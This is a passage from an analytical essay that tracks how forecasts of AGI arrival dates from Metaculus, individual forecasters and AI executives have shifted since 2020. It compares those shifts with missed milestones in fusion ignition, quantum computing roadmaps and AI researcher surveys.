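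Nobody has held the Loebner contest since 2019, and AI companies have little reason to spend money on an Atari game. A system's developers could settle the question with a credible statement that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote. The official arrival date is then the day somebody first described the system in public, which could be long before the vote. So a system that qualifies may already exist while the question stays open.

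This can affect the date slope. Suppose AI systems could already pass all four tests, and that every year there was a one in five chance that someone would run them. The hazard rate would then be constant, and the forecast date would move back one year every year, however fast AI improved. Traders have noticed the problem. One bet "no" in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market on the same milestone, because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified system" rule.

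Metaculus also dropped its original requirement that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which a model trained on much of the internet could hardly meet. The change made the milestone slightly easier to reach, so it may account for a little of the movement towards earlier dates.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) covers the harder milestone, which requires abilities that only some people have. According to the copy of the criteria in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine and can send it images and audio as well as text. It must also have expertise in many fields, succeed on hard intelligence tests and have enough robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions, according to The Decoder's summary.

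### The two series since 2020

The table lists the medians for both milestones. The values up to spring 2023 come from The Decoder, those for February 2025 and February 2026 come from 80,000 Hours, and the rest come directly from Metaculus.

| Forecast made in | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
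| February 2025 | – | 2031 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Probably autumn 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The last row comes from an undated copy of Metaculus's question list. It seems to be newer than the July figures, but this isn't certain.

The table does not show a large swing in the early years. A forum user who read values off the graph reported that the date for weakly general AI fell to 2032 by August 2020 and had risen to 2047 by October 2021. Nobody else seems to have recorded these two values. If they are right, the date fell by 18 years and then rose by 15 within two years. Only about 20 people had entered forecasts at the beginning, compared with 747 in spring 2023 and about 1,800 now, so a few new forecasters could have caused swings of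 this size. The small number of early forecasters also makes the starting value of 2050 less reliable.

These are the date slopes for the later and better-supported part of the record.

| Period | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 to spring 2023 | −17 | −26 |
| Spring 2023 to July 2026 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Spring 2023 to the newest value | 0.4 to 0.5 | −0.3 |

Nearly all of the well-known shortening in these forecasts happened in a single year. Over the next three years both dates moved later, the easier milestone's by almost a year per year. The delay in running old tests may be part of the reason, since it affects the easier milestone more. In the newest values, the date for general AI is about a year earlier than it was in spring 2023, whereas a few months ago it was later. Both differences are tiny compared with the change in the year before spring 2023.

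Since spring 2023, the expected wait has fallen from nearly three years to about one for weakly general AI, and from eight and a half years to about four for general AI. But the wait for weakly general AI grew from about 20 months in August 2025 to about 25 in July 2026, and the wait for general AI grew by about a year between February 2025 and February 2026.

Between February 2025 and February 2026, the forecast dates for a 25% and a 50% chance of general AI each moved two years later, according to 80,000 Hours. This reversed the earlier compression of forecasts, which TechBullion (2026) described as "accelerating" in an article published early that year, *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years*.

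### How much of the slip was due to waiting

Some of the slip would have happened without any bad news. In August 2025, forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving within about four months. It hadn't arrived by late July 2026, and by then more than a third of the August forecast's probability was on dates that had already passed. The median of the remaining probability was in July 2029, assuming the probability was spread evenly within each quarter of the distribution.

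The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, about eleven months earlier than that, and the newest value is at least 22 months earlier. So the forecasters seem to have taken good news about AI into account while their published date was moving later. This estimate is rough, because old forecasts that nobody has updated may put a lot of probability on dates that have already passed.

The same check gives a different result for general AI in 2025. The February 2025 forecast implied that general AI had about a 12% chance of arriving each year in the near term and about 10% a year after that. Without news, the median should have slipped by a little over a year by February 2026. It slipped by two years, so either forecasters saw news that suggested a later arrival, or the group came to include more people who already expected one.

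Between August 2025 and the newest forecast, the 25% date for weakly general AI moved later, from January to September 2026, while the 75% date moved earlier, from June 2030 to November 2029. The 25% date has behaved a little like the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away. It was five months away in July 2025, four months away in August, and again close to the present a year later.

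### Who is forecasting

80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters who used the same definition of general AI as Metaculus gave it only a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who follow AI more closely, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. Part of the difference is due to Samotsvety forecasting a year later, since Metaculus' forecast date for general AI fell by more than two decades during that year.

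Some of the participation is not serious. On Anthony's (2020) question about when weakly general AI will arrive, users can vote on "key factors" that might affect the date. In October 2025, a Chinese war over Taiwan had 27 votes, an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna had 22, and AI agents that could reliably carry out more than 50 steps in a row had one.

### Two lines drawn in 2023

In 2023 somebody downloaded the Metaculus forecasts for general AI, fitted a straight line to them and extended it to the point where the predicted arrival date equalled the date of the forecast. The line had a slope of −5.5 and reached that point on 9 October 2025. A slightly earlier download had given a slope of −6.5 and a date in June 2025. Another reader suggested using only the forecasts from 2022 onwards, which changed the slope to −16 and the date to 31 October 2023.

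Both dates passed without AGI arriving, and the question is still open. Readers had objected at the time that the data didn't follow a straight line, because the forecast date had drifted later throughout 2021 and then moved earlier. One reader saw an upside-down V peaking around December 2021, but couldn't think of anything that had happened in AI that month to explain it. Another saw a single large drop in early 2022 followed by little change. The second reading has held up best so far.

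The longer line fit poorly even the forecasts it was meant to extend. In spring 2023 it stood at about 2039, while forecasters were predicting 2031, because the forecasts from 2020 and 2021 pulled it up. Applying the same slope from the actual forecast would have given a crossing in the summer of 2024. The shorter line left out the old data, but it assumed that forecasters would keep revising at the rate of one large revision.

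Unbiased forecasters would not keep moving a date earlier by a predictable 16 years per year. Nordhaus found that successive revisions were correlated, so some further shortening in 2023 would not have been surprising, but extending the trend until the predicted date met the current date required much more than that. Extrapolating from the James Webb telescope's planned launch dates failed for a similar reason, although it predicted a launch that was too late instead of too early.

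The Metaculus forecast also seems to have started dropping before AI researchers shortened theirs, which was still 2059 for HLMI in August 2022. Several impressive language and image models came out in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT. Metaculus users may have reacted to those models before most researchers did, though the two groups were forecasting different milestones.

### Two forecasters who keep revising

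Following one person's forecasts avoids the problem of newcomers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, one of the leaders of Samotsvety, wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with several colleagues in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might take over AI research and become far more capable than people. Their dates below come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). They define AGI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

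| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
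| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

(The April 2026 dates subtract the 1.5 years by which the two say they shortened their forecasts.)

Kokotajlo's first few entries are less exact than they look. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of AGI by 2040, which AI Futures Project translated years later into "something like" a median of 2070. His November 2020 entry is about a "point of no return" instead of AGI. Still, his big revision clearly came about two years before the fall on Metaculus. Lifland's came mostly between 2022 and 2024, so the general shortening after 2020 combines individual revisions made at quite different times.

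Kokotajlo didn't move his date in the two years after December 2022, a slope of 0. During 2025 he moved it more than three years later, from 2027 to the end of 2030, and in early 2026 he moved it about a year and a half earlier. Between April 2025 and April 2026, his date moved about one year later, so his horizon stayed at roughly three years. Lifland's date moved by about two years over the same period. A critic could fairly say that Kokotajlo's AGI forecast behaved like the fusion joke for that year. But one year is too short to say more, and a forecaster who gives AGI a good chance of arriving soon should expect to move the date later if it doesn't.

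The reasons the forecasters gave for their revisions are more informative than the slope. They include new evidence about AI, corrections to a forecasting model and the influence of other people. Lifland shortened his forecast in 2022 because he had badly underestimated AI's progress on two standard tests. He shortened it again in mid-2024, partly, he thinks, because he had spent a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner. In July 2025 he moved it later, after corrections to the forecasters' own model and new evidence that AI sped up programmers less than he had thought.

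Several newspapers made the change look larger than it was by comparing the new dates with 2027, which the authors had considered the *most likely* single year for AGI. In a forecast with a long tail, the most likely year usually comes before the median. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, about two and a half years, while the comparison with 2027 suggests three and a half. Some reports also attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo because the model's website displayed Lifland's by default.

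### Why they moved earlier again

The forecast of April 2026 rests mostly on an earlier milestone, the "automated coder". AI reaches it when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

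Kokotajlo and Lifland had been extrapolating figures from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. They had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months, but after new measurements Kokotajlo revised the doubling time to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would have to succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced this to one year. He made that second change because a new Anthropic model had impressed him, not directly because of measurements.

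In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added another way of forecasting the automated coder. It starts from the "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model takes the uplift minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

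log₂(19 / 1) × 5 ≈ 21 months

and gives May 2028. The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. Kokotajlo takes 1.04, from a METR study that METR itself thinks came out too low, as roughly the lowest plausible value. With that figure the wait is 44 months and the date is in spring 2030. In a survey of Anthropic's staff the average was 4, which gives autumn 2027.

A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for each. The three forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit that their existing views may have biased them.

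AI Futures Project's forecasters gave slightly earlier dates in August, but these aren't directly comparable with the dates in the table. The new forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown by governments. The forecasters had not previously been clear about whether they assumed this, and some of them already did. Adding the assumption can make a forecast date earlier even if nobody has changed their mind about AI. The project had published no further update by late November.

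### Fifteen records side by side

Other public forecasters moved in the same directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts 15 records, most from individuals who had published at least two dates for roughly the same milestone. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several moved them later, including Metaculus and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

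So new users probably weren't the only cause of the reversals on Metaculus. But the 15 records are far from independent. Kokotajlo, for example, announced his August 2025 date after what he called a good conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, another of the 15. FutureSearch's author also chose people whose judgement he trusted, and acknowledges that a few of them use definitions that fit only loosely.

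He also admits that he more or less knew which direction his forecast would move next. He rightly concluded that he should revise it at once.

### Kurzweil's fixed date

Ray Kurzweil has hardly revised his forecast. He forecast human-level AI for 2029 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and repeated the year in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024, so the date slope is 0. His horizon has shrunk from 30 years, as in the joke, to about three.

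Kurzweil deserves credit for this consistency, which makes his forecast easy to check, but it isn't necessarily a sign of good forecasting. The news over those 27 years was first disappointing and then very encouraging, and somebody who took it into account would probably have moved the date at least a little. If AGI arrives in 2029, the forecast will have been remarkably accurate, but the unchanged date gives almost no information about the progress made since 1999.

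### Do executives keep AGI a few years away?

Critics suspect that the heads of AI companies always predict AGI in two or three years, soon enough to excite investors. They point to Elon Musk, who said almost every year from 2015 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. In January 2025, leaders of AI companies were saying AGI would arrive in two to five years, according to 80,000 Hours.

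Amodei's forecasts are the best test because he has given several dates. On a podcast in August 2023, he said an AI that seemed "basically like a generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. In February 2025, he expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. TechBullion reported that at Davos in January 2026 he said AGI would probably come within a few years, possibly by 2027.

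If these are all forecasts of the same thing, the middle of the stated range moved from early 2026 to about mid-2027 in two and a half years, a date slope of roughly 0.6. The date receded, but the horizon shrank from two and a half years to one and a half. The slope is approximate because "possibly by" does not indicate a median.

Amodei's defenders say he was talking about two different milestones. Conversing like an educated person for an hour is much easier than doing original research, and AI arguably managed the first on time. His critics answer that a "generally well-educated human" and a "highly intelligent" one are nearly the same, and that he never explained the difference. If the defenders are right, his first date was about correct and his forecast did not slip.

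Todd scored recent short-range predictions and found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. This habit has a predictable effect on the date slope. If a leader always understates the remaining wait by a factor of *k*, the stated wait falls by 1/*k* years per calendar year, so

date slope = 1 − 1/*k*

For *k* between 1 and 3, the slope lies between 0 and about 0.7, a range that includes Amodei's 0.6. A leader like this is too optimistic every time, but the stated wait still shrinks to zero by the time the technology arrives. For a constant horizon, the stated wait would have to be too short by an unlimited factor.

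Musk's forecasts fit the suspicion better. According to TechBullion, he predicted AGI by 2025, then by 2026, and in January 2026 he said it would come by the end of that year. The article misreports the date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, so it isn't a very reliable source, but AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also records a missed prediction by Musk, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Two dates are very little evidence, though, and he didn't postpone the second when it was less than a year away.

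Other personal forecasts have been too vague to test. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean anything from five and a half years (2,000 days) to nearly 25 (9,000 days). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%, but a single forecast isn't enough to tell whether his horizon is constant or shrinking.

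Some sceptics looked at company accounts instead. In 2025 one of them pointed out that Anthropic expected revenue of $34.5 billion in 2027, less than a "country of geniuses" should earn. The company's financial plans were more cautious than the dates it gave in public, which supports the suspicion that the dates were partly for show. But the plans were also too cautious, since by September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, according to Todd.

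Anthropic has officially predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, tries to define it precisely enough to check, and gives it around a 6% chance of coming true.

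## Intermediate forecasts that have come due

Nobody can score a forecast of commercial fusion or HLMI until the technology arrives. But forecasters have also given dates for intermediate steps, and many of those dates have passed. If the steps come earlier or later than forecast, the final date should shift in the same direction.

How far a missed intermediate forecast should move the final date depends on what caused the error. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 expects a first step in 2025 and the finished technology ten years later, in 2035. If the first step takes until 2030, the final date moves to at least 2040. But that step took twice as long as planned, so if the forecaster was equally optimistic about the rest, the remaining ten years become twenty and the final date is 2050.

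### Ignition, ten years late

In 2005 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons and pays for the National Ignition Facility, set up a campaign to reach ignition. By 2010 the campaign's planned end had slipped a year, to September 2012, and its cost had grown from $1.6 billion to over $2 billion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*. The last of the campaign's seven key milestones, a "gain of 1", was due between July and September 2012 (Quintenz 2012, *Inertial Fusion in NNSA*).

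Gain is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in, so it depends on where one measures the input. Here are the ratios for the first successful shot and the record shot.

| Energy put in | December 2022 (3.15 MJ out) | April 2025 (8.6 MJ out) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy reaching the fuel itself | – | About 400 |
| Energy reaching the fuel capsule | About 10 | – |
| Laser light delivered to the target | 1.5 | 4.1 |
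| Electricity for the lasers (about 300 MJ) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Insiders were still confident in early 2012. In February the laboratory's director for laser fusion energy expected break-even in roughly six to 18 months, National Geographic (2012) reported. In March a colleague said the laboratory had everything it needed to succeed that fiscal year. According to the Department of Energy's *Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012), NNSA convened outside reviewers at the end of May and asked each of them for the probability of ignition by 31 December, which they judged to be extremely low.

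The reviewers were right. The campaign ended that September with five of its seven milestones complete, having reached about a tenth of the conditions for ignition, according to Nuclear News (2013). By 2016 NNSA was describing the question as "if" the laser could reach ignition and "not when", the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. The laser reached ignition six years later, so the agency had become too pessimistic after first being too optimistic.

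On 5 December 2022 the target gain passed 1, just over ten years after the deadline. The facility had met the Lawson criterion, which compares the heating of the fuel with its energy losses, in August 2021, according to *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026). The forecast clearly missed its deadline by either measure, but nobody had to change the definition to count the eventual result as a success. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022) says the December 2022 shot surpassed criteria that the National Research Council had set in 2007.

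The laboratory had also said that the first commercial plant was 20 years away, or about 2032. If those 20 years are counted from ignition, the ten-year delay alone moves the plant to 2042. The campaign that began in 2005 was meant to take about six years and took about 17, nearly three times as long. Stretching the remaining 20 years by the same factor gives a date in the late 2070s. That is probably too pessimistic, since an unexpected physics problem in one step needn't recur in the others, but 2032 is hard to defend on either assumption.

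Progress has been faster since 2022, with experimenters nearly tripling the energy output, partly through better capsules. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* reports that one new design, in which the amount of tungsten in the shell changes gradually instead of in sharp steps, produced up to 2.2 times the neutron yield of the most similar earlier shot. Higher gain would improve the economics of a laser power plant, but the plant would still need cheap capsules in huge numbers, lasers that fire continually and a way to breed tritium.

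### A quantum roadmap for 2007 and 2012

In 2002 a panel of physicists wrote a plan for ARDA, which funded research for the US intelligence agencies. The 2004 update, *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap*, set goals for 2007 that needed about ten physical qubits and goals for 2012 that needed about 50. At the time, most of the field was working with single qubits, and only a few approaches could handle even a small number.

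The panel called its destination "a desired outcome, not a prediction", so it would be unfair to score the goals as median forecasts. But it also wrote that it was "realistic to predict" small-scale fault-tolerant computing within a decade. Most of the comments it received were that the goals were ambitious yet attainable, and it considered making the timetable more aggressive.

| Goal | Due | Achieved | By what standard |
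|---|---|---|---|
| Correct errors repeatedly in one logical qubit | 2007 | 2011 | Innsbruck physicists managed three rounds with trapped ions, correcting one of the two kinds of error |
| Make quantum information last longer | 2007 | 2024 | A logical qubit on Google's Willow chip outlived the best physical one |
| Move a logical qubit's state to other physical qubits with high fidelity | 2007 | 2024 | Quantinuum teleported one between sets of trapped ions |
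| Run a concatenated error-correcting code | 2012 | 2005 | Physicists used four atomic nuclei in a liquid |
| Approach the limit of what ordinary computers can simulate | 2012 | 2019 | Google used 53 qubits without error correction |
| Run a simple algorithm on several logical qubits | 2012 | 2023 | A Harvard-led team used up to 48, discarding runs with detected errors |

The panel's main goal for 2012 was a concatenated code, which protects each qubit of one error-correcting code with another code. Physicists achieved this seven years early, using a technique that the panel itself thought unsuitable for large machines. Their experiment combined two small codes against particular kinds of noise and was very different from the 50-qubit machine the panel had in mind. It met the main goal as literally worded, but the accompanying goals were met seven to eleven years late.

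Several other rows also change under a looser or stricter reading. For example, repeated correction of both kinds of error came about a decade after the Innsbruck experiment. But under any reasonable standard, most of the roadmap ran years behind schedule, so forecasts that relied on it to date a code-breaking machine should have moved later. Nobody surveyed experts regularly before 2019, so we don't know whether their forecasts did.

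Sevilla and Riedel's 2020 extrapolation now seems to have put quantum error correction somewhat too late. Experts' estimated date for breaking RSA-2048 has hardly moved since 2022, which is consistent with this.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

In its first survey, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers about HLMI and 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. In 2023, Alexander graded their median forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, AI reached six milestones earlier than the researchers had expected and missed or was late for another six. He judged the forecasts for winning at poker (2019) and writing a high-school history essay (2023) exactly right.

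Levermore (2023) scored the same forecasts for AI Impacts and got a similar result. The researchers had expected nine milestones by then, and he judged that ten had happened. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), was 0.21. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

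The researchers did only a little better than a coin flip, but they had no strong bias towards early or late dates. Their score would have been 0.26 if they had multiplied all the waits by 1.5, and 0.29 if they had divided them by 1.5.

Some of their forecasts were much too early. They were 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* before 2023, but it didn't. They had also expected AI to beat the best *StarCraft* players by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. Neither had happened when Alexander wrote.

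### Dates for things that had already happened

In the summer of 2022 AI Impacts repeated the questions with the same wording. When Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023, nine milestones had been reached before the respondents' median dates. None could have been late yet, because the earliest median date was 2024. Respondents also gave dates by which they thought each milestone had a 10% chance of being reached. If those dates had been accurate, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have been reached before them, but eight already had been.

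AI had already reached some of the milestones before the 2022 survey began. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at poker, including a World Series champion, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach that level in 2027. The 2016 respondents had expected it in 2019, so the forecast date moved eight years later in six years, a slope of 1.3. The 2022 respondents also expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2025, four years after Alexander thinks it first did.

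One objection is that the poker question was a trick question. People may have assumed that a survey about the future would list only unsolved problems, and that they must have misunderstood the question. Alexander answers with ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed. His judges ruled that it met five milestones that were still unsolved when the researchers answered. The researchers had expected those milestones to take four to ten years.

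That is a good answer, though one program solved the five tasks, so they are closer to one surprise than to five. The grading is also uncertain, because Alexander's two tables differ on whether AI could already transcribe speech as well as a person or turn a video into a 3D model.

He suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for a problem's difficulty, whatever year they are asked. Over the six years, the median milestone's predicted date moved three years later, a date slope of 0.5, halfway between a fixed date and the fusion joke. The predicted dates for a few distant milestones moved earlier. The date for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a very hard university maths contest, moved from 2051 to 2027. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a nearly perfect score on a Putnam paper, about 25 years before the original forecast and a year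 or two before the revised one.

The surprises of 2022 gave researchers good reason to forecast an earlier arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and they did so in the next survey. But experts seem to have kept underestimating how well AI would do on tests. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

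### Forecasts for 2025

People who expect AGI soon have made better forecasts of test scores. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about the year ahead. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results. The last column divides the actual change by the predicted change, so 100% means progress matched the forecast.

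| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result | Share of the forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
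| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, per year | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

(The starting scores include OpenAI's o3 model, whose results arrived while some people had already answered.)

The median forecast was close on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. It was least accurate on the measures outside the laboratory. Revenue was nearly double the forecast, while public concern barely rose. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI thinks they would have forecast only about $19 billion even with the correct figure of $6.4 billion.

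Forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear danger from medium to high, which it did. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats. That may well be right, but a model could also qualify for the higher rating by helping beginners with known ones.

### AI 2027 at two thirds of its predicted speed

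AI Futures Project made bolder predictions in its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that the measurable quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. The group later put the pace nearer 75%.

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, an event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take 37 months, so April 2027 would become May 2028. At 75%, it would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. A forecaster who noticed the slower pace could correct for it once, but one who kept expecting the original pace to start immediately would have a date slope of 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. Fusion dates slip for the same reason when researchers keep assuming full funding.

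The same year of progress therefore gave Kokotajlo and Lifland reason to move their dates later, which they did in 2025. But a researcher who still expected AI to need many years for tasks it could already do had reason to move their dates earlier.

The 65% averages very different results. AI's uplift to software engineers scored very low, while revenue was ahead of the scenario. In a reply published on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that the low score was mostly because they had changed their minds about the level of uplift, and much less because uplift had grown slowly. When they wrote the scenario, they hadn't seen METR's finding that AI tools could slow programmers down. They now think uplift at the end of 2025 was about as high as they had originally believed it was at the start of that year. AI Futures Project accepts that the grade may therefore be unfairly harsh.

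### When tests fall early and the job remains

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would clearly do better than them within five years, or possibly ten. Programs did learn to match radiologists on some kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ many radiologists, who also deal with unusual cases, compare old images, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the result. Similarly, self-driving cars could handle ordinary roads years before anybody trusted them without a driver, and Elon Musk kept promising driverless operation within about a year.

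Sceptics of short AGI forecasts think test scores could mislead in the same way. Suppose AGI needs both skill at problems with clear answers, which benchmarks measure, and an ability they don't measure, such as running a messy project for a year. A forecaster who expects the measured skill in 2030 and the unmeasured one in 2040 would forecast AGI for 2040, and would have no reason to change that date if the measured skill arrived in 2026.

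Few forecasters are that certain about the order. Someone who gives a 30% chance that the measured skill will arrive last should bring the mean date forward by about 0.3 years for each year it comes early, at least for small changes. The shift should be larger if the two skills are related, since a surprise in one is then evidence about the other. Much of the argument over AGI dates is about this link, so both sides may accept every score in the table above and still disagree by decades.

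According to Epoch AI, for example, Lifland and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away, differ mainly on how much benchmarks reveal about the remaining distance. The 2025 survey didn't settle this, because respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the tests only slightly better than those who expected it sooner, and the difference was not statistically significant. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's HLMI dates.

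RE-Bench shows how large the gap can be between a benchmark and real work. It is meant to measure the automation of AI research, and by the end of 2025 the best recorded score was above the human baseline. But that score covered only five of the benchmark's seven problems, and every problem has quick feedback and a clear measure of success. Real research involves enormous code bases, several jobs at once and long waits to learn whether an idea worked.

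### Revenue and uplift

The best reply to the sceptics is that companies are paying for AI, which they wouldn't do if it were only good at tests. The revenue of the three companies in the survey grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, while many respondents had extrapolated two- to threefold growth. By September 2026, Anthropic alone was earning revenue at more than twice the rate of all three companies together at the end of 2025. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models are becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only at the slower rate predicted by people with long timelines. Epoch AI mostly agrees, but thinks the revenue figures may be a counterexample.

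Revenue shows that AI progress extends beyond benchmarks. But it is a poor measure of the distance to AGI, because a program that does a tenth of the work in millions of jobs can earn a lot of money without being able to do any of those jobs alone. Companies may also buy AI because they hope it will be useful later. Revenue of $65 billion a year is also only about a thousandth of wages worldwide.

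Uplift is more relevant to the question because it measures how much faster people do real work with AI, but nobody has measured it well. METR's study estimated a speedup of 1.04 times and Anthropic's staff estimated 4 times, a range compatible with almost any view of AGI. Staff can also misjudge their own speed, and faster programming doesn't necessarily mean faster research.

The automated coder would be a much better test than either, because a company can't reach that milestone while its engineers still do essential work that no benchmark measures. Kokotajlo's date for it is 2028 and Lifland's is 2030, both earlier than most of the AGI dates.
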